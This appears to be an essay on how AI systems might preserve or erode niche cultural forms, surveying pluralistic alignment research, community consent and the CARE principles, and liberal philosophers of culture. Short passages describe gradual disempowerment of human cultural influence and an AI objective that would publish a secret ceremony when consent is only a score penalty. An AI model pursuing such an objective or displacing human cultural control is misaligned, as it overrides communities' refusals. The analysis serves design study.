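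An Overton-pluralistic model gives the whole range of reasonable answers. It is named after the Overton window, the range of political ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. Such a model would offer several dishes if asked about carp. Whether it would include funazushi depends on what "reasonable" means. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if there is some evidence for it or if "significant swaths of the population would agree" with it. Funazushi might qualify on the evidence, because people have made and eaten it for a very long time. One way they suggest to decide what is reasonable is to poll people and require a minimum level of support, which funazushi would probably not reach.

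Ordinary training may already push models slightly in this direction, since long chatbot answers tend to include a few perspectives, as *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) notes. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes training one small model to cover the range of perspectives directly. An earlier system, Modular Pluralism, used separate models for different communities and another model to merge their answers. A Sorbian community could in principle have its own model in such a system, if there were enough Lower Sorbian text to train it.

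A steerable model takes on a perspective when someone asks for it. This would suit people who already practise a niche form. A cook who says she lives by Lake Biwa would get advice suited to that area, even if nobody else wanted it. But the model wouldn't help someone who has never heard of funazushi and so never asks about it. Sorensen and colleagues also worry that overly broad perspectives hide differences among the people they describe. For example, a model steered to "Japanese food" might just suggest sushi.

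A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as the population would, so a 5 per cent minority gets the correct share of answers overall, 5 per cent. But many niche forms are far smaller. If 0.01 per cent of people practise a form, it gets one answer in 10,000, and a user who asked for a dinner idea every evening would wait about 27 years, on average, to hear of it. Sorensen and colleagues themselves list the approach's "proportional nature" as a limitation, though their worry is that common opinions may be harmful.

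The target therefore depends heavily on the choice of population. A cultural form favoured by 0.01 per cent of the world's people could be favoured by most people in a single valley, and a model matched to that valley would mention it often. Sorensen and colleagues ask whose distribution a general chatbot should match, but they don't have an answer.

*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) presents a method for making a model's answers proportional without data on who belongs to which group. The method infers from the comparisons alone which mixtures of groups could have produced them, and trains the model in proportion. Developers can also adjust it to favour the answer that beats every other in a head-to-head vote. This would help popular forms and hurt rare ones, so anyone who wanted to protect rare forms would leave it off.

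### A separate model for each group, or a floor for the worst-off

Another remedy is to train several reward models rather than rely on a single pooled one. *PAFO* (2026) observes that a model trained on everyone's data mostly learns what the majority likes. It trains that model further on each smaller group's comparisons to produce one specialised model per group. The method needs labels showing which group each person belongs to.

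*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) divides people by country. A general reward model first scores the pairs that people in one country compared. The method discards the pairs on which the general model matches the country's preferences, since these add nothing specific to that country, and trains on the rest. It gives less weight to preferences that diverge from the general model, to keep the country's model balanced. That may be sensible for political opinions, but it would also give less weight to distinctive tastes in food, such as a taste for fermented carp. Countries are also too large a unit for preserving culture. A German reward model would reflect the preferences of Lower Sorbian speakers almost as little as a global one would.

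Learning from smaller groups also has problems. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) points out that narrow groups leave too little data for each model, broad groups hide the differences inside them, and people do not stay in fixed groups. An ulama player may also be a Mexican, a teenager and a football fan, and it isn't obvious which of these groups should determine what an assistant tells them.

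Developers also can't count on better reward models alone to solve this. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026) compared many reward models and found that those with high scores on standard tests did not consistently behave well on social questions. Some models avoided certain stereotypes and reinforced others, and an overall bias score could hide both. Models that were better at avoiding stereotypes were sometimes worse at following the context. This could matter for culture, because a model that avoids linking a dish to a people may do so even when the user has just said where she lives.

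Once there are several reward models, somebody has to decide how to combine them. A maximin objective trains the language model to make the worst-served group as satisfied as possible. In the carp example, suppose each group's satisfaction is the share of answers it likes. If B's share is *q*, the satisfaction of the five is *q* and that of the 95 is 1 − *q*. The lower of the two is highest when *q* is one half, so B's share rises from 5 per cent to 50 per cent.

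With a thousand groups, each caring only about its own form, every form gets 0.1 per cent of the answers, regardless of how many people practise it. A form with 0.01 per cent of practitioners therefore gets ten times the share it would get from proportional answers. Among the remedies that change what everybody hears, this one probably gives niche forms the largest share.

It is also the easiest to object to. Half of the answers about carp would now disappoint 95 people in 100. A region that split itself into twenty groups would get twenty shares, much as splitting entries inflates an inventory. Finding the worst-served group requires comparing satisfaction across groups, which is impossible using only comparisons between answers. A maximin objective protects only the groups that somebody has defined and collected data from.

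### Answers too alike to choose between

All these remedies work only if the data contain the minority's preferences. Zhang and colleagues, most of them at Meta, tested whether they do, and their results are the best evidence so far on what a model can learn from raters' choices.

They first surveyed 15,000 people, with a nationally representative sample of 3,000 in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday requests from a set of 60, such as a request for travel tips or a wedding toast, and chose the best of four answers to each. One was the ordinary answer from Llama-3.3-70B, a Meta language model, and the researchers had picked the other three by hand to lean in different directions.

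For most requests, the directions came from two scales that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel drew from a worldwide survey of values. One runs from traditional values, such as religion and family authority, to secular-rational values. The other runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values.

People in every country spread widely over both scales, but the countries looked much alike. Zhang and colleagues think the similarity may be due to the requests being so ordinary. With so little difference between countries, the survey provides little evidence about whether a model could learn what makes one culture's preferences different from another's.

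The researchers then gave the same requests to 21 leading language models of the time and had another model, GPT-4o, judge where the answers fell. In English, nearly all of them fell on the secular-rational and self-expression side, which covered only 41 per cent of the people surveyed. The models spread out a little more in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some moved towards traditional and survival values.

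The 41 per cent comes from the main analysis, which left out every choice of the ordinary Llama answer because including it gave one side an extra candidate. But people chose that answer often, from 35 per cent of the time in India to 61 per cent in the United States, so many users evidently like the standard style well enough. When the researchers put those choices back, people's scores shifted towards self-expression, although a substantial minority in every country still leaned towards survival values.

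The sameness of the models matters because developers usually run a model several times, with some randomness, and then ask raters to choose among the answers. Zhang and colleagues compare this to offering someone an apple or a banana when they want a mamey, a tropical fruit. On average, only 15 per cent of sets of four answers contained a traditional one, and 30 per cent contained one that leaned towards survival values. Changing the amount of randomness did not reliably help, since it varies the words more than the values.

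Their alternative is negatively correlated sampling, in which one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. In practice, they told one model to write four answers at once that "represent diverse values". Traditional answers then appeared in 60 per cent of sets and survival answers in 53 per cent.

To see whether this helped with learning, they built three versions of an existing dataset called PRISM, in which the candidate answers came from one model run repeatedly, from 21 different models, or from one model using the new method. GPT-4o chose the answer that best fitted a given value, and the researchers trained two Llama models on those choices in four different ways. They then measured how often the trained model expressed the value more strongly than the original did. Fifty per cent means that it learned nothing. These are the results for the larger model with direct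 preference optimisation, a method that trains on the comparisons without a separate reward model:

| Value to learn | One model, run repeatedly | 21 models | One model, new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 49.8% | 52.9% | 81.6% |
| Secular-rational | 51.0% | 51.9% | 64.0% |
| Survival | 58.1% | 60.0% | 85.2% |
| Self-expression | 59.0% | 61.5% | 87.1% |

Using 21 models instead of one barely helped, but adding a single sentence of instruction helped a great deal. Zhang and colleagues write in summary that further training raised scores from near chance to around 70 to 90 per cent, though their full results are more mixed, with several figures for secular-rational values near 55 per cent. Just showing the smaller model examples of survival-leaning choices left it at 43 per cent, below chance.

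The negative result is stronger, as the researchers say. If a model cannot learn two of the broadest differences in human values from the usual data, it is unlikely to learn anything from that data about a local dish such as funazushi. The positive result depends on the same two scales and on an AI judge that both labelled the data and scored the outcome.

It also depends on the model having learned about a cultural form, which may not be the case for niche ones. Zhang and colleagues argue that models have learned about traditional values but don't express them by default, so a better instruction can bring them out. But if a village's way of curing fish was never in the training data, no instruction will get the model to offer it as a candidate. In a smaller, earlier study, about 200 people in each country also wrote their own preferred answers to four requests. That seems more promising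 for rare forms, because a person can name a dish that no model would have suggested.

The team used the new method to collect Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. Two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. Raters explained their choice in 44 per cent of the comparisons, which gives researchers some of the reasons behind the choices. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 requests, so researchers can see how opinion divides on a single question as well as on average.

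The dataset is much better than its predecessors, but it still covers niche forms poorly. If 0.01 per cent of people practise a form, a random group of 3,603 would be expected to include 0.36 practitioners, so most likely none. A developer would need about a million raters to find a hundred. The raters were also not a random group. They all needed some English, and those over 55 had so much trouble with the software that staff had to help them by video call, which is a problem if the people who know a craft are mostly old. A developer could instead go to Lake Biwa or Sinaloa and recruit practitioners directly, but to do that for every niche form, somebody would first have to list the forms.

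## The view that communities should decide

If a developer went to Lake Biwa to recruit funazushi makers, some might refuse. An inventory has no obvious place to record a refusal, and someone who declines to compare answers provides no data for training a reward model. People who think communities should decide want the refusal to count. Their target for an AI would be the conditions under which people can keep, change or drop a practice, rather than a stock of dishes, games and recordings.

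The best reason to let communities decide is that practices change. Suppose a family shortens its fermentation from a year to six months because the younger members like a milder taste. If an inventory defines the dish by a year of fermentation, this change counts as damage. An AI that aimed to preserve the conditions for the practice would instead check whether the lake still has carp, whether anyone who wants to learn can find a teacher, and whether the family wanted the change or gave in to a supermarket buyer. If the carp and teachers are still there and the family wanted the change, nothing has gone wrong. Recording every recipe would not save the dish if the carp disappeared.

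### Facts without their context

A thick description of an action includes what it means to the people involved. The anthropologist Clifford Geertz explained the idea with a twitch and a wink, which are the same movement of the eyelid, though only the wink is a message. *Too Much Alignment; Not Enough Culture* (Orlowski, Norhashim and Koh, 2025) applies thick description to language models. "Players may touch the ball only with their hips" is an accurate but thin description of ulama, because it leaves out what it means for María Herrera to teach her late husband's game to their grandchildren.

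Orlowski and colleagues complain that developers mostly treat culture as a collection of facts and survey answers sorted by nationality, religion or language. They compare culture to a fractal, a shape that shows as much detail close up as from far away, so no amount of data can fully capture it. In their view, an answer is culturally aligned only if the model represents some limited cultural context well enough, the model can give answers with layers of meaning, and the answer responds to the context and intent of the particular request. Because of the last requirement, they conclude that only a single exchange can be culturally aligned, not a model in general, and that the user is the one who can judge whether it is.

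This would undermine any score averaged over thousands of requests. But the argument is not backed by an experiment, and the example of the wink shows only that thin records are inadequate, since anthropologists write their thick descriptions down. Orlowski and colleagues ask for better data about narrower contexts. Their point about who can judge is harder to answer, because an outsider can't tell whether a description of ulama has captured what the game means to its players. That is a good reason to have players assess what an AI says about their game, but it does not yet give them the right to veto what it says.

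### Asking again for each system

A speaker of Lower Sorbian might welcome a spell checker but object to a chatbot that writes hymns. *Rethinking AI Cultural Alignment* (Bravansky, Trhlik and Barez, 2025) argues that no general survey of values can settle such cases, so developers should ask people about each system and each use of it.

Their evidence about people comes from earlier research, which found, for example, that marginalised communities sometimes place unexpected trust in medical AI and that national attitudes to military AI can differ sharply. Their own experiment tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. They gave it 72 survey questions, each with two possible answers, and told it to respond as someone from a given country would. It either picked an option, reasoned before picking one, or wrote something open-ended such as an editorial. They then scored how closely its answers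 matched those of real people, with 1 as a perfect match.

| | Picks an option | Reasons, then picks | Writes freely | Free writing with no clear answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 29% |
| China | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 40% |
| Japan | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 31% |
| India | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 32% |

Bravansky and colleagues take this as proof that cultural alignment depends on how people interact with a system. The pattern holds in all four countries, but the differences are small and the margins of error overlap. For questions with two options, this score is usually 1 minus the gap between the share of people and the share of model answers choosing an option. A score of 0.70 would then mean an average gap of 30 percentage points, so the style of question mattered much less than the overall mismatch between people and the model.

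The last column is better evidence for their view. When GPT-4o wrote freely, the researchers could not classify about a third of its texts as taking a side, and they left those texts out of the scores. A multiple-choice test is therefore a poor guide to what a model does when someone asks it for an article. Bravansky and colleagues acknowledge that they used only one theory of culture, one model and one task.

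### Why it matters that people take part

Another argument, from Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), is that the economy, culture and states have served human interests partly because they could not run without people. As AI replaces human labour and thought, that dependence weakens. The researchers use the term "gradual disempowerment" for the slow loss of human influence over these systems, without a sudden takeover by machines.

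*Memetic Capture* (Sahoo, 2026) explains how this works for culture. Beliefs and practices spread from person to person, and one that ruins its followers tends to disappear with them. This provides a weak safeguard against harmful ones. AI can now produce stories and music, choose which ones reach an audience, and replace the friends and teachers with whom people work out what they think. If machines carried on a practice by themselves, it could spread no matter how it affected people.

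Ulama still has the safeguard of needing people to play it. BBC Alba has less of this safeguard, because software could write Gaelic programmes and decide who sees them. Gaelic speakers would then only watch, even though the hours of Gaelic on air might increase.

Nobody has tested this argument directly, and it supports participation more than diversity. Human participation ties a culture to the interests of the people who take part. Parents who stop speaking Lower Sorbian to their children are taking part in culture as fully as anyone, and speaking German may serve their interests better.

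Sahoo argues that culture shapes what people want, so a community whose tastes AI has already changed may feel no loss and agree to further change. Sahoo concludes that consent alone offers little protection, and that regulators must act before companies release new kinds of cultural AI. This is awkward for anyone who wants communities to decide, because outsiders could dismiss any community's consent as a result of AI's influence. But priests, schools and television also shaped what people wanted, and few would say that this made all of those people's later choices worthless. It seems reasonable to consult people early, but not to overrule every community that welcomes AI.

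### What people want left out

The Google survey that borrowed UNESCO's categories also asked people whether AI should leave parts of their culture alone. Van Liemt and colleagues ran it online from September 2024 to January 2025. Respondents chose, from a list of 19 social identities, the three that mattered most to them when thinking about culture. The most common choices were religion or tradition (48 per cent), family (39), nationality (36) and ethnicity or tribe (34).

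They then asked whether any aspects of the respondent's culture should never appear in generative AI tools.

| | Respondents | Yes | No | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cameroon | 56 | 43% | 34% | 23% |
| United Arab Emirates | 533 | 42% | 33% | 25% |
| Italy | 529 | 41% | 32% | 28% |
| India | 514 | 39% | 39% | 21% |
| Indonesia | 484 | 35% | 43% | 22% |
| Japan | 320 | 35% | 30% | 35% |
| Nigeria | 410 | 34% | 45% | 22% |
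| Germany | 504 | 33% | 37% | 30% |
| United States | 498 | 32% | 35% | 33% |
| France | 510 | 29% | 37% | 34% |
| Brazil | 464 | 28% | 40% | 32% |
| South Korea | 505 | 28% | 43% | 29% |
| Mexico | 302 | 23% | 41% | 36% |

Van Liemt and colleagues call this a "significant global consensus", which is too strong. No country had a majority for "yes", and in eight countries more people said "no" than "yes". Still, going by the country figures, about a third of all respondents said "yes", which is a lot of people for a developer to ignore.

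When respondents who said yes explained what they meant, people in every country mentioned religion and tradition, including sacred objects, symbols, practices and texts. A Nigerian respondent named prayers, and one in Cameroon named language and ancestral libations. Many people in Europe and Brazil mentioned music and art, and people in Germany, South Korea and the United States mentioned historical traumas. Some respondents objected more to how a subject was treated than to the subject itself. For example, one Brazilian did not want samba or Carnival shown commercially and out of context.

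None of the published examples is a dish or a sport, though a Mexican respondent named "traditions and language". Van Liemt and colleagues do not report how people ranked sport and audiovisual media for sensitivity, so we can't tell from this survey whether people would guard them as closely as prayer.

The samples are uneven too. Cameroon had only 56 respondents. Nobody in the Nigerian sample was over 34, and more than half of the United States sample was under 25, so the survey largely missed the older people who are often in charge of a ritual. Respondents answered in a dominant language of their country, which would have been German for a speaker of Lower Sorbian. A national sample can also contain several cultures: one person in the Emirates wanted to protect the pyramids and other Egyptian monuments.

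Even so, an AI that maximised coverage would go against some of these wishes, and it might well begin with the most serious cases. A database has the same blank whether nobody got round to recording a ceremony or its elders deliberately kept it out. Unrecorded forms add the most to coverage, so the AI would gain most by seeking out what people had withheld. Filling in the blanks reduces cultural erasure but can increase the violation of cultural values, which *Cultural Incongruencies in Artificial Intelligence* (Prabhakaran, Qadri and Hutchinson, 2022) lists as a separate harm.

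Van Liemt and colleagues suggest that a model should never generate certain sacred material, and should generate other religious material only when it can be highly accurate. They also suggest making refusals more or less likely depending on the user's location. But location doesn't reliably show whether someone has permission to use the material. A model might refuse to produce a prayer in Lagos but produce it in London, and a Nigerian in Lagos who wanted help with her own prayers might not get it.

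### Who controls the record

Indigenous peoples have gone further than most in writing rules for such cases. *The CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance* (Carroll, Garba and colleagues, 2020) describes four principles that grew out of a 2018 workshop in Botswana. The participants were responding to the FAIR principles of open science, under which data should be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. Those are qualities of the data, whereas CARE concerns the people whom the data describe and the purpose of using them.

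The C in CARE stands for collective benefit, which means that the people concerned should gain from the data. Authority to control means that they set the rules and take part in decisions about data that others already hold. Responsibility means that anyone who works with the data must build a respectful relationship with the community and invest in the community's own capacity to use data. Ethics means that Indigenous peoples themselves judge the harms, benefits and possible future uses. The principles cover oral histories, clan knowledge and stories as well as censuses and health records.

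Carroll and colleagues distinguish rights-holders from stakeholders. A 2007 United Nations declaration affirms that an Indigenous nation holds rights as a political body. A charity that provides health care to the nation's members has an interest in the data but not the same authority. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance's *CARE Directs Us Home* (2025) calls CARE a minimum standard and gives priority to a people's own rules, so that data users answer to specific rights-holders.

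The alliance wants the principles to cover data that others collected in the past. A museum can do this by returning a tape or locking it away. An AI company can delete a song from its files, but it can't easily remove what a trained model has learned from it. The principles are also much easier to apply to a nation with a council than to people who like funazushi, a dish of fermented carp, and no United Nations declaration identifies who holds the rights to that dish.

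### From a principle to an objective

An AI developer still needs something to build. Sahoo proposes an index of human influence over culture, which regulators would calculate for each country or region:

index = *w*₁ × production + *w*₂ × selection + *w*₃ × participation + *w*₄ × diversity.

Production is the share of people's attention that goes to works made mainly by humans. Selection is the share of decisions about what to distribute that humans meaningfully control. Participation is the share of social time that people spend with each other rather than with AI. Diversity is the variety of AI output relative to that of local human output, capped at 1. Citizens' assemblies, with guaranteed places for minorities, would set the weights, which sum to 1. Communities could also exclude their material from AI training or set conditions on its use.

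The index would detect a shift from human to machine culture, but it could miss the loss of a niche form. If BBC Alba closed and its viewers moved to English dramas written by humans, the production term would not change. The diversity term can improve when human culture becomes less varied. If AI output has a variety of 1 and human output a variety of 2, the term is 0.5. If human variety then falls to 1.25, the term rises to 0.8. Sahoo acknowledges that the assemblies would have to reset the standard if AI reduced human variety.

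An AI's objective could include a penalty for impact, meaning the difference between what happens when it acts and what would have happened if it had done nothing. This would discourage a system from flooding a small language with machine-written text. The penalty has to apply to the whole system and not to each conversation, because one suggestion to fry a carp has almost no impact, but ten million might change what people eat. And if Lower Sorbian would continue to decline without the AI, an AI that helped a teacher triple her classes would be penalized, so the designers would need to exempt changes that people had asked for.

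Keeping options open seems closer to what supporters of this view want. For each form, the AI would estimate the chance that people could practise it in 20 years if they chose to, and would avoid anything that lowered that chance. Nobody would be required to practise it. To keep fish fermentation possible, for example, the AI would care about the lake, the teachers and the free time of people who might learn. It would also give weight to grandchildren who can't vote yet. However, the best way to keep an option open may be to record it, and the elders may have refused to allow recording.

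Consent therefore has to limit what the AI may do, rather than count as one item in its score. Suppose an AI gains 1 point for each form it documents and loses 5 for each breach of consent. It will publish a secret ceremony if doing so lets it document six other forms. A rule that forbids breaches outright prevents this trade, but the designers must still decide how to interpret silence. Treating silence as refusal removes a village that nobody has contacted from the model's answers, while treating it as consent takes away the village's chance to refuse. One compromise is to let the AI mention what is already public and require permission for anything more, although some of that public material was released without permission.

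### Who speaks for a community

The survey figures suggest how divided communities are. Ulama players, for example, already disagree about tourism. If half of them wanted an AI-made coaching video and half did not, a developer following the rule "let the community decide" would still not know what to do.

Requiring everyone to agree gives each person a veto. If 20 people practise a cultural form and each independently has a 10 per cent chance of objecting, the chance that nobody objects is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent. Majority rule avoids this, but it lets a majority in the village outvote a minority, just as pooling comparisons worldwide lets large groups outvote small ones. A sensible rule might depend on whether the community can undo the decision. A majority could be enough to approve a trial of a coaching app, since players can stop using it, but a few serious objections should probably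 block the release of a secret song, since the release can't be undone.

A related problem is who speaks for a community. A developer will find it easiest to talk to whoever has an office and answers email, such as a university club in Mexico City, and may never hear from a ball-maker in the mountains. Sahoo warns that organised interests could capture the assemblies, and that asking for "the values of community X" can freeze an identity that its members still dispute. The proposed remedies include choosing assembly members by lot, rotating them and reviewing decisions regularly. These would help, but they depend on knowing who belongs to the community and can be in the draw, and few villages have a register of, for example, the people who cure fish.

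Even a well-run vote means little if a community can afford only one of the options. A council of Lower Sorbian speakers might have the right to refuse a company's translation system but no money to build another, so it would have to accept the company's terms or go without. Some communities do build their own tools, as the Māori broadcaster Te Hiku Media has done, but that takes engineers and years of funding. The duty in CARE to invest in a community's capacity therefore matters as much as the right to control data. The budget for this is limited, as in Weitzman's ark problem, so somebody has to decide which communities get engineers first.

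A community might also make a choice that supporters of this view regret. Sahoo accepts that an assembly could legitimately welcome AI into its culture even if the index fell, and would respect that choice while keeping the means to reverse it. Reversal is easy with a coaching app. But if the last families who speak a language decide to raise their children in another one, as they have the right to do, grandchildren who want to learn the language may have nobody to teach them.

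## The view that cultures should be free to change, mix or disappear

Some philosophers would say that nothing has gone wrong if the last families who speak Lower Sorbian choose to raise their children in German. They think cultures matter only for what they do for people, so an AI that aimed to preserve cultures would have the wrong aim.

### People and their options

The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah grew up in Kumasi, Ghana, where guests at the Asante king's festival take phone calls until the king arrives. Some Western visitors wince at this intrusion on what they see as a timeless ritual. *The Case for Contamination* (Appiah, 2006), an essay that draws on his book *Cosmopolitanism*, argues that their worry is misplaced because individuals are what matter morally, and variety is valuable because individuals are entitled to options. Appiah follows John Stuart Mill, who held that people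 differ too much for one way of life to suit them all. But if variety matters because it serves free people, it cannot justify trapping people in a way of life they want to leave.

In villages near Kumasi, a man used to farm a chief's land with his mother's clan and expect to pass the farm on. Now cocoa pays badly, and young people can leave for the towns. Appiah sympathises with the farmers who are sad about this, but says that nobody may force their children to stay and that nobody can afford to subsidise thousands of such villages for ever.

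Appiah is happy to pay for Welsh bardic festivals, drumming classes and recordings of Maori oral narratives. He objects when outsiders try to keep a people "authentic", for instance by stopping imports of baseball caps so that the Zao of Vietnam keep wearing red headdresses. A preservationist might answer that the Zao can no longer afford the silk. Appiah calls that a genuine problem, but one of poverty, and thinks that if the Zao get richer and still wear T-shirts, that is their choice.

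Appiah's reasoning applies well to funazushi. It supports helping a household that stops making the dish because carp has become too expensive, but not one whose members would rather eat something else.

It works less well for a language, because one family's choice changes what the others can choose. Suppose a family gets 10 points from speaking Lower Sorbian if all its neighbours do, 5 if half of them do, and so on in proportion, but always gets 6 from German. While everyone speaks Sorbian, nobody wants to switch. Then a new employer leads so many families to switch to German that fewer than 60 per cent still speak Sorbian. Each remaining family now does better by switching too, and eventually they all have 6 points instead of 10, even though each chose freely. Appiah asks of the Zao, "Shouldn't the choice be theirs?", but the Sorbian families could have kept the benefits of their language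 only by choosing together.

Appiah also rejects the idea that Western media turn audiences into copies of Westerners. Researchers interviewed viewers of American soap operas and found that they interpreted the shows through their own culture. After watching *Days of Our Lives*, a Zulu student called Sipho decided that he should be able to talk to his father as a friend, but he rejected old-age homes. This is decent evidence that viewers are not passive, but it doesn't show that local broadcasters keep their viewers. BBC Alba could lose its whole audience to American dramas even if Gaelic speakers interpreted them through their own culture.

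AI may also influence people more than television does, because it could draft Sipho's next letter to his father, which a soap opera could not do. Gardels reports in *The Babelian Tower Of AI Alignment* that Arthur Mensch, who runs the French AI company Mistral, has complained that American models are "shaping our cultural understanding of the world". Mensch sells a rival product, but his worry is reasonable.

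### Living from several cultures at once

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron argues in *Minority Cultures and the Cosmopolitan Alternative* (1992) that people do not need an intact culture to live well. If they did, even those who care only about individuals might want to protect cultures. The paper takes its picture of the modern self from the novelist Salman Rushdie. Waldron accepts that people need stories and examples to make sense of their choices, but argues that these need not all come from one culture. A child can learn about courage from a Bible story, a Greek myth and a Japanese cartoon without first fitting them together. Waldron also warns that, in practice, communal loyalties are often long-standing hatreds of neighbouring groups.

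The economist Tyler Cowen argues in *Creative Destruction* (2002) that trade makes societies more alike while widening the choices inside each, as the road did for the two valleys. *Cultural Dissent*, a law article, describes the same trend in modern society generally. Trade also brings materials and customers. Musicians in Trinidad made steel drums out of oil barrels, and foreign demand helped to raise the price of kente, the Asante silk cloth, until a fine one for a man cost more than the average Ghanaian earned in a year. Appiah notes that the higher price isn't bad for the weavers.

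Tourism has helped ulama in much the same way. Trade mostly helps forms that produce something to sell, such as kente, which foreigners can buy without weaving it themselves. It does less for a language like Lower Sorbian, because people have to learn it before they can enjoy a conversation in it. Cowen's claim can also be true while niche forms disappear, as happened when the supermarket reached the two valleys.

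Waldron's mixture also has a weakness, because it depends on people who keep up the traditions it draws from. A Berliner who eats funazushi once a year depends on a household that makes it every year. In *Belonging in the cosmopolitan imaginary*, the sociologist Calhoun criticizes cosmopolitans for mistaking their own privileged kind of belonging for freedom from belonging. Their privilege doesn't make them wrong, but if that household also chose to sample a bit of everything instead of making funazushi, the Berliner would have fewer traditions to sample.

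### Culture as the setting for choices

Will Kymlicka, a Canadian political philosopher, starts from individual freedom, as Appiah does, and defends special rights for minorities. *Culture, Context and Equality* (Ashcroft, 2013) sets out his reasoning before criticising it. He argues that people need to be able to choose and revise their plans in life, and that their culture is a "context of choice" which supplies the options and gives them meaning. Justice requires a state to correct disadvantages that people did not choose, though not to subsidise their tastes. Since nobody chooses the culture they are born into, the state should support minority cultures that are weak through no fault of their members.

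Kymlicka uses "culture" to mean something large, with schools, media, workplaces and public offices that share a language. His argument therefore suits Lower Sorbian much better than the other test cases. A state can avoid having an official religion, but it has to run its schools and courts in some language. In the *Review of Constitutional Studies*, Kymlicka adds that human rights alone can't settle such matters, and that applying them without minority rights could make injustice between ethnic groups worse. For example, the right to free speech lets a Sorbian teacher publish a newspaper but doesn't determine which language her school uses.

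Funazushi looks more like a taste, which the state need not subsidise. A television genre is even further from a context of choice. BBC Alba might deserve support because it helps sustain Gaelic, but Kymlicka's argument would give nobody grounds to object if the channel replaced a Gaelic drama with a Gaelic quiz show.

Kymlicka replies to Waldron that the cosmopolitan is only enjoying one very diverse culture, a reply Waldron discusses in a later article. Someone who eats Chinese food and listens to Italian opera in San Francisco still works, votes and goes to school in English. This is a good answer, but it is awkward for Lower Sorbian, whose speakers also speak German and so already have a large and healthy context of choice. *Liberal Multiculturalism Reconsidered* adds that people can fully assess their values only by comparing them with those of other cultures. Kymlicka's standard of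 freedom therefore seems to require contact with outsiders, which is often how a small language loses speakers.

Kymlicka's view doesn't guarantee that a culture will survive. He wants a culture's condition to depend on its members' choices rather than the majority's. If Sorbian schools got the same money per pupil as German ones and families still chose German, he would have little to object to. His view differs from a common belief, described by the political theorist Patten, that treating people equally means ensuring that their cultures survive and succeed equally.

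Charles Taylor, another Canadian philosopher, does want cultures to survive. He argues in *The Politics of Recognition* (1992) that people's sense of who they are depends partly on how others see them, so a demeaning picture of a group can harm its members. He also defends Quebec's laws to protect French, including limits on which parents may send their children to English-language schools. These laws are meant to ensure that later generations still include French speakers, not only to serve the people who speak French now. Taylor accepts this as long as the state protects basic rights.

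This would give an AI a reason to treat the survival of Lower Sorbian as a goal in itself. Appiah would object on behalf of the children. His objection is stronger against closing the German school to them, which would take away an option, than against teaching them Sorbian for an hour a week, which takes up some of their time but gives them an extra option.

Taylor's argument about recognition also explains part of what troubles ulama players about the "living fossil" label. Applied to food, however, it would protect Italian cuisine, which is in no danger, better than it would protect funazushi, a dish of fermented carp. The uproar over carbonara showed how closely many Italians tie their identity to their cooking, while few people's sense of themselves can depend on funazushi.

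### Keeping what already exists

Most people who love funazushi want it to last because they like it, not because they are thinking about recognition or the setting for their choices. *Cultural Success* cites the philosopher Samuel Scheffler's observation that being attached to something generally includes wanting it to flourish and be preserved, and asks whether people have a right to that success. But some people's attachment to a dish doesn't by itself oblige anyone else to make it.

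In *Rescuing Conservatism* (2011), the socialist political philosopher G. A. Cohen defends the wish to keep things as reasonable. He argues that someone who values a thing has reason to keep that particular thing, not just the amount of value it holds. Suppose ulama is worth 8 points and a designer invents a ball game worth 9, but there are only enough players for one of them. A system that maximised value would replace ulama, but Cohen would keep it. He accepts, however, that a large enough gain can justify a loss.

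An AI could follow his view by accepting a replacement only if

value of the new thing > value of the old thing + *m*,

where *m* is the extra weight given to what already exists. With *m* at 0 the AI replaces ulama, and with *m* at 2 it keeps it. If *m* is enormous the AI never lets anything go. Cohen gives no figure, so a designer would have to choose one, but even a small *m* would stop a machine from swapping old games for slightly better new ones every week.

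This argument protects dishes and games well, because it doesn't require them to be anyone's whole culture or identity. Cohen also recognises personal value, which a thing has through its place in somebody's life, and ulama clearly has that for María Herrera. But her reason to keep the game doesn't oblige her grandchildren to play it if they prefer football. The argument also doesn't support reviving a game that has died out. It might persuade a ministry to fund language lessons, but it gives parents little reason to raise their children in a language they find useless. Television genres replace one another so often that most viewers would accept a low *m* for them.

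### Snapshots of something that moves

An AI that followed Cohen would have to know what the existing thing is. Waldron pointed out that preserving a culture often means picking a favourite version and insisting on it, which can damage the ability to adapt that kept the culture going. In *Who Owns Culture*, the legal scholar Susan Scafidi prefers the term "cultural products" to stress that people keep creating them, often for a market.

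Appiah gives examples from clothing. The cloths most people think of as traditionally West African, known as Java prints, arrived in the 19th century with Javanese batiks sold by the Dutch. Herero women in Namibia wear a dress based on what German missionaries wore, but in colours the missionaries would not have chosen. The silk for kente always came from Asia through traders. An AI preserving West African dress as it was in 1800 would have kept out Java prints, which it would have protected as traditional if it had started in 1950.

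*The Invention of Tradition* (1983), edited by the historians Eric Hobsbawm and Terence Ranger, collects many such cases. Hugh Trevor-Roper's chapter credits the modern kilt to an 18th-century English ironmaster. Ranger's chapter is more worrying for anyone designing an AI to preserve culture, because it describes how colonial officials in Africa wrote down flexible customs and then enforced the written versions as if they were ancient. Hobsbawm distinguishes custom, which can change while people follow it, from invented tradition, which is presented as fixed. An AI that enforced a database's description of a custom could quickly turn it into an invented tradition.

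None of this shows that recent traditions are worthless. Appiah wore kente as best man at a Scottish wedding where the groom wore a kilt, and people could enjoy this without either tradition being ancient. In *Tribalism and the Myth of the Framework*, Waldron applies Karl Popper's ideas to identity politics and goes further, calling it futile and inauthentic for people who know how other societies live to try to recover the old attitude to tribal custom. That may be true of anyone who wants custom to go unquestioned again, but it is too harsh on the students in Mexico City, who choose to play ulama even though they know all about football.

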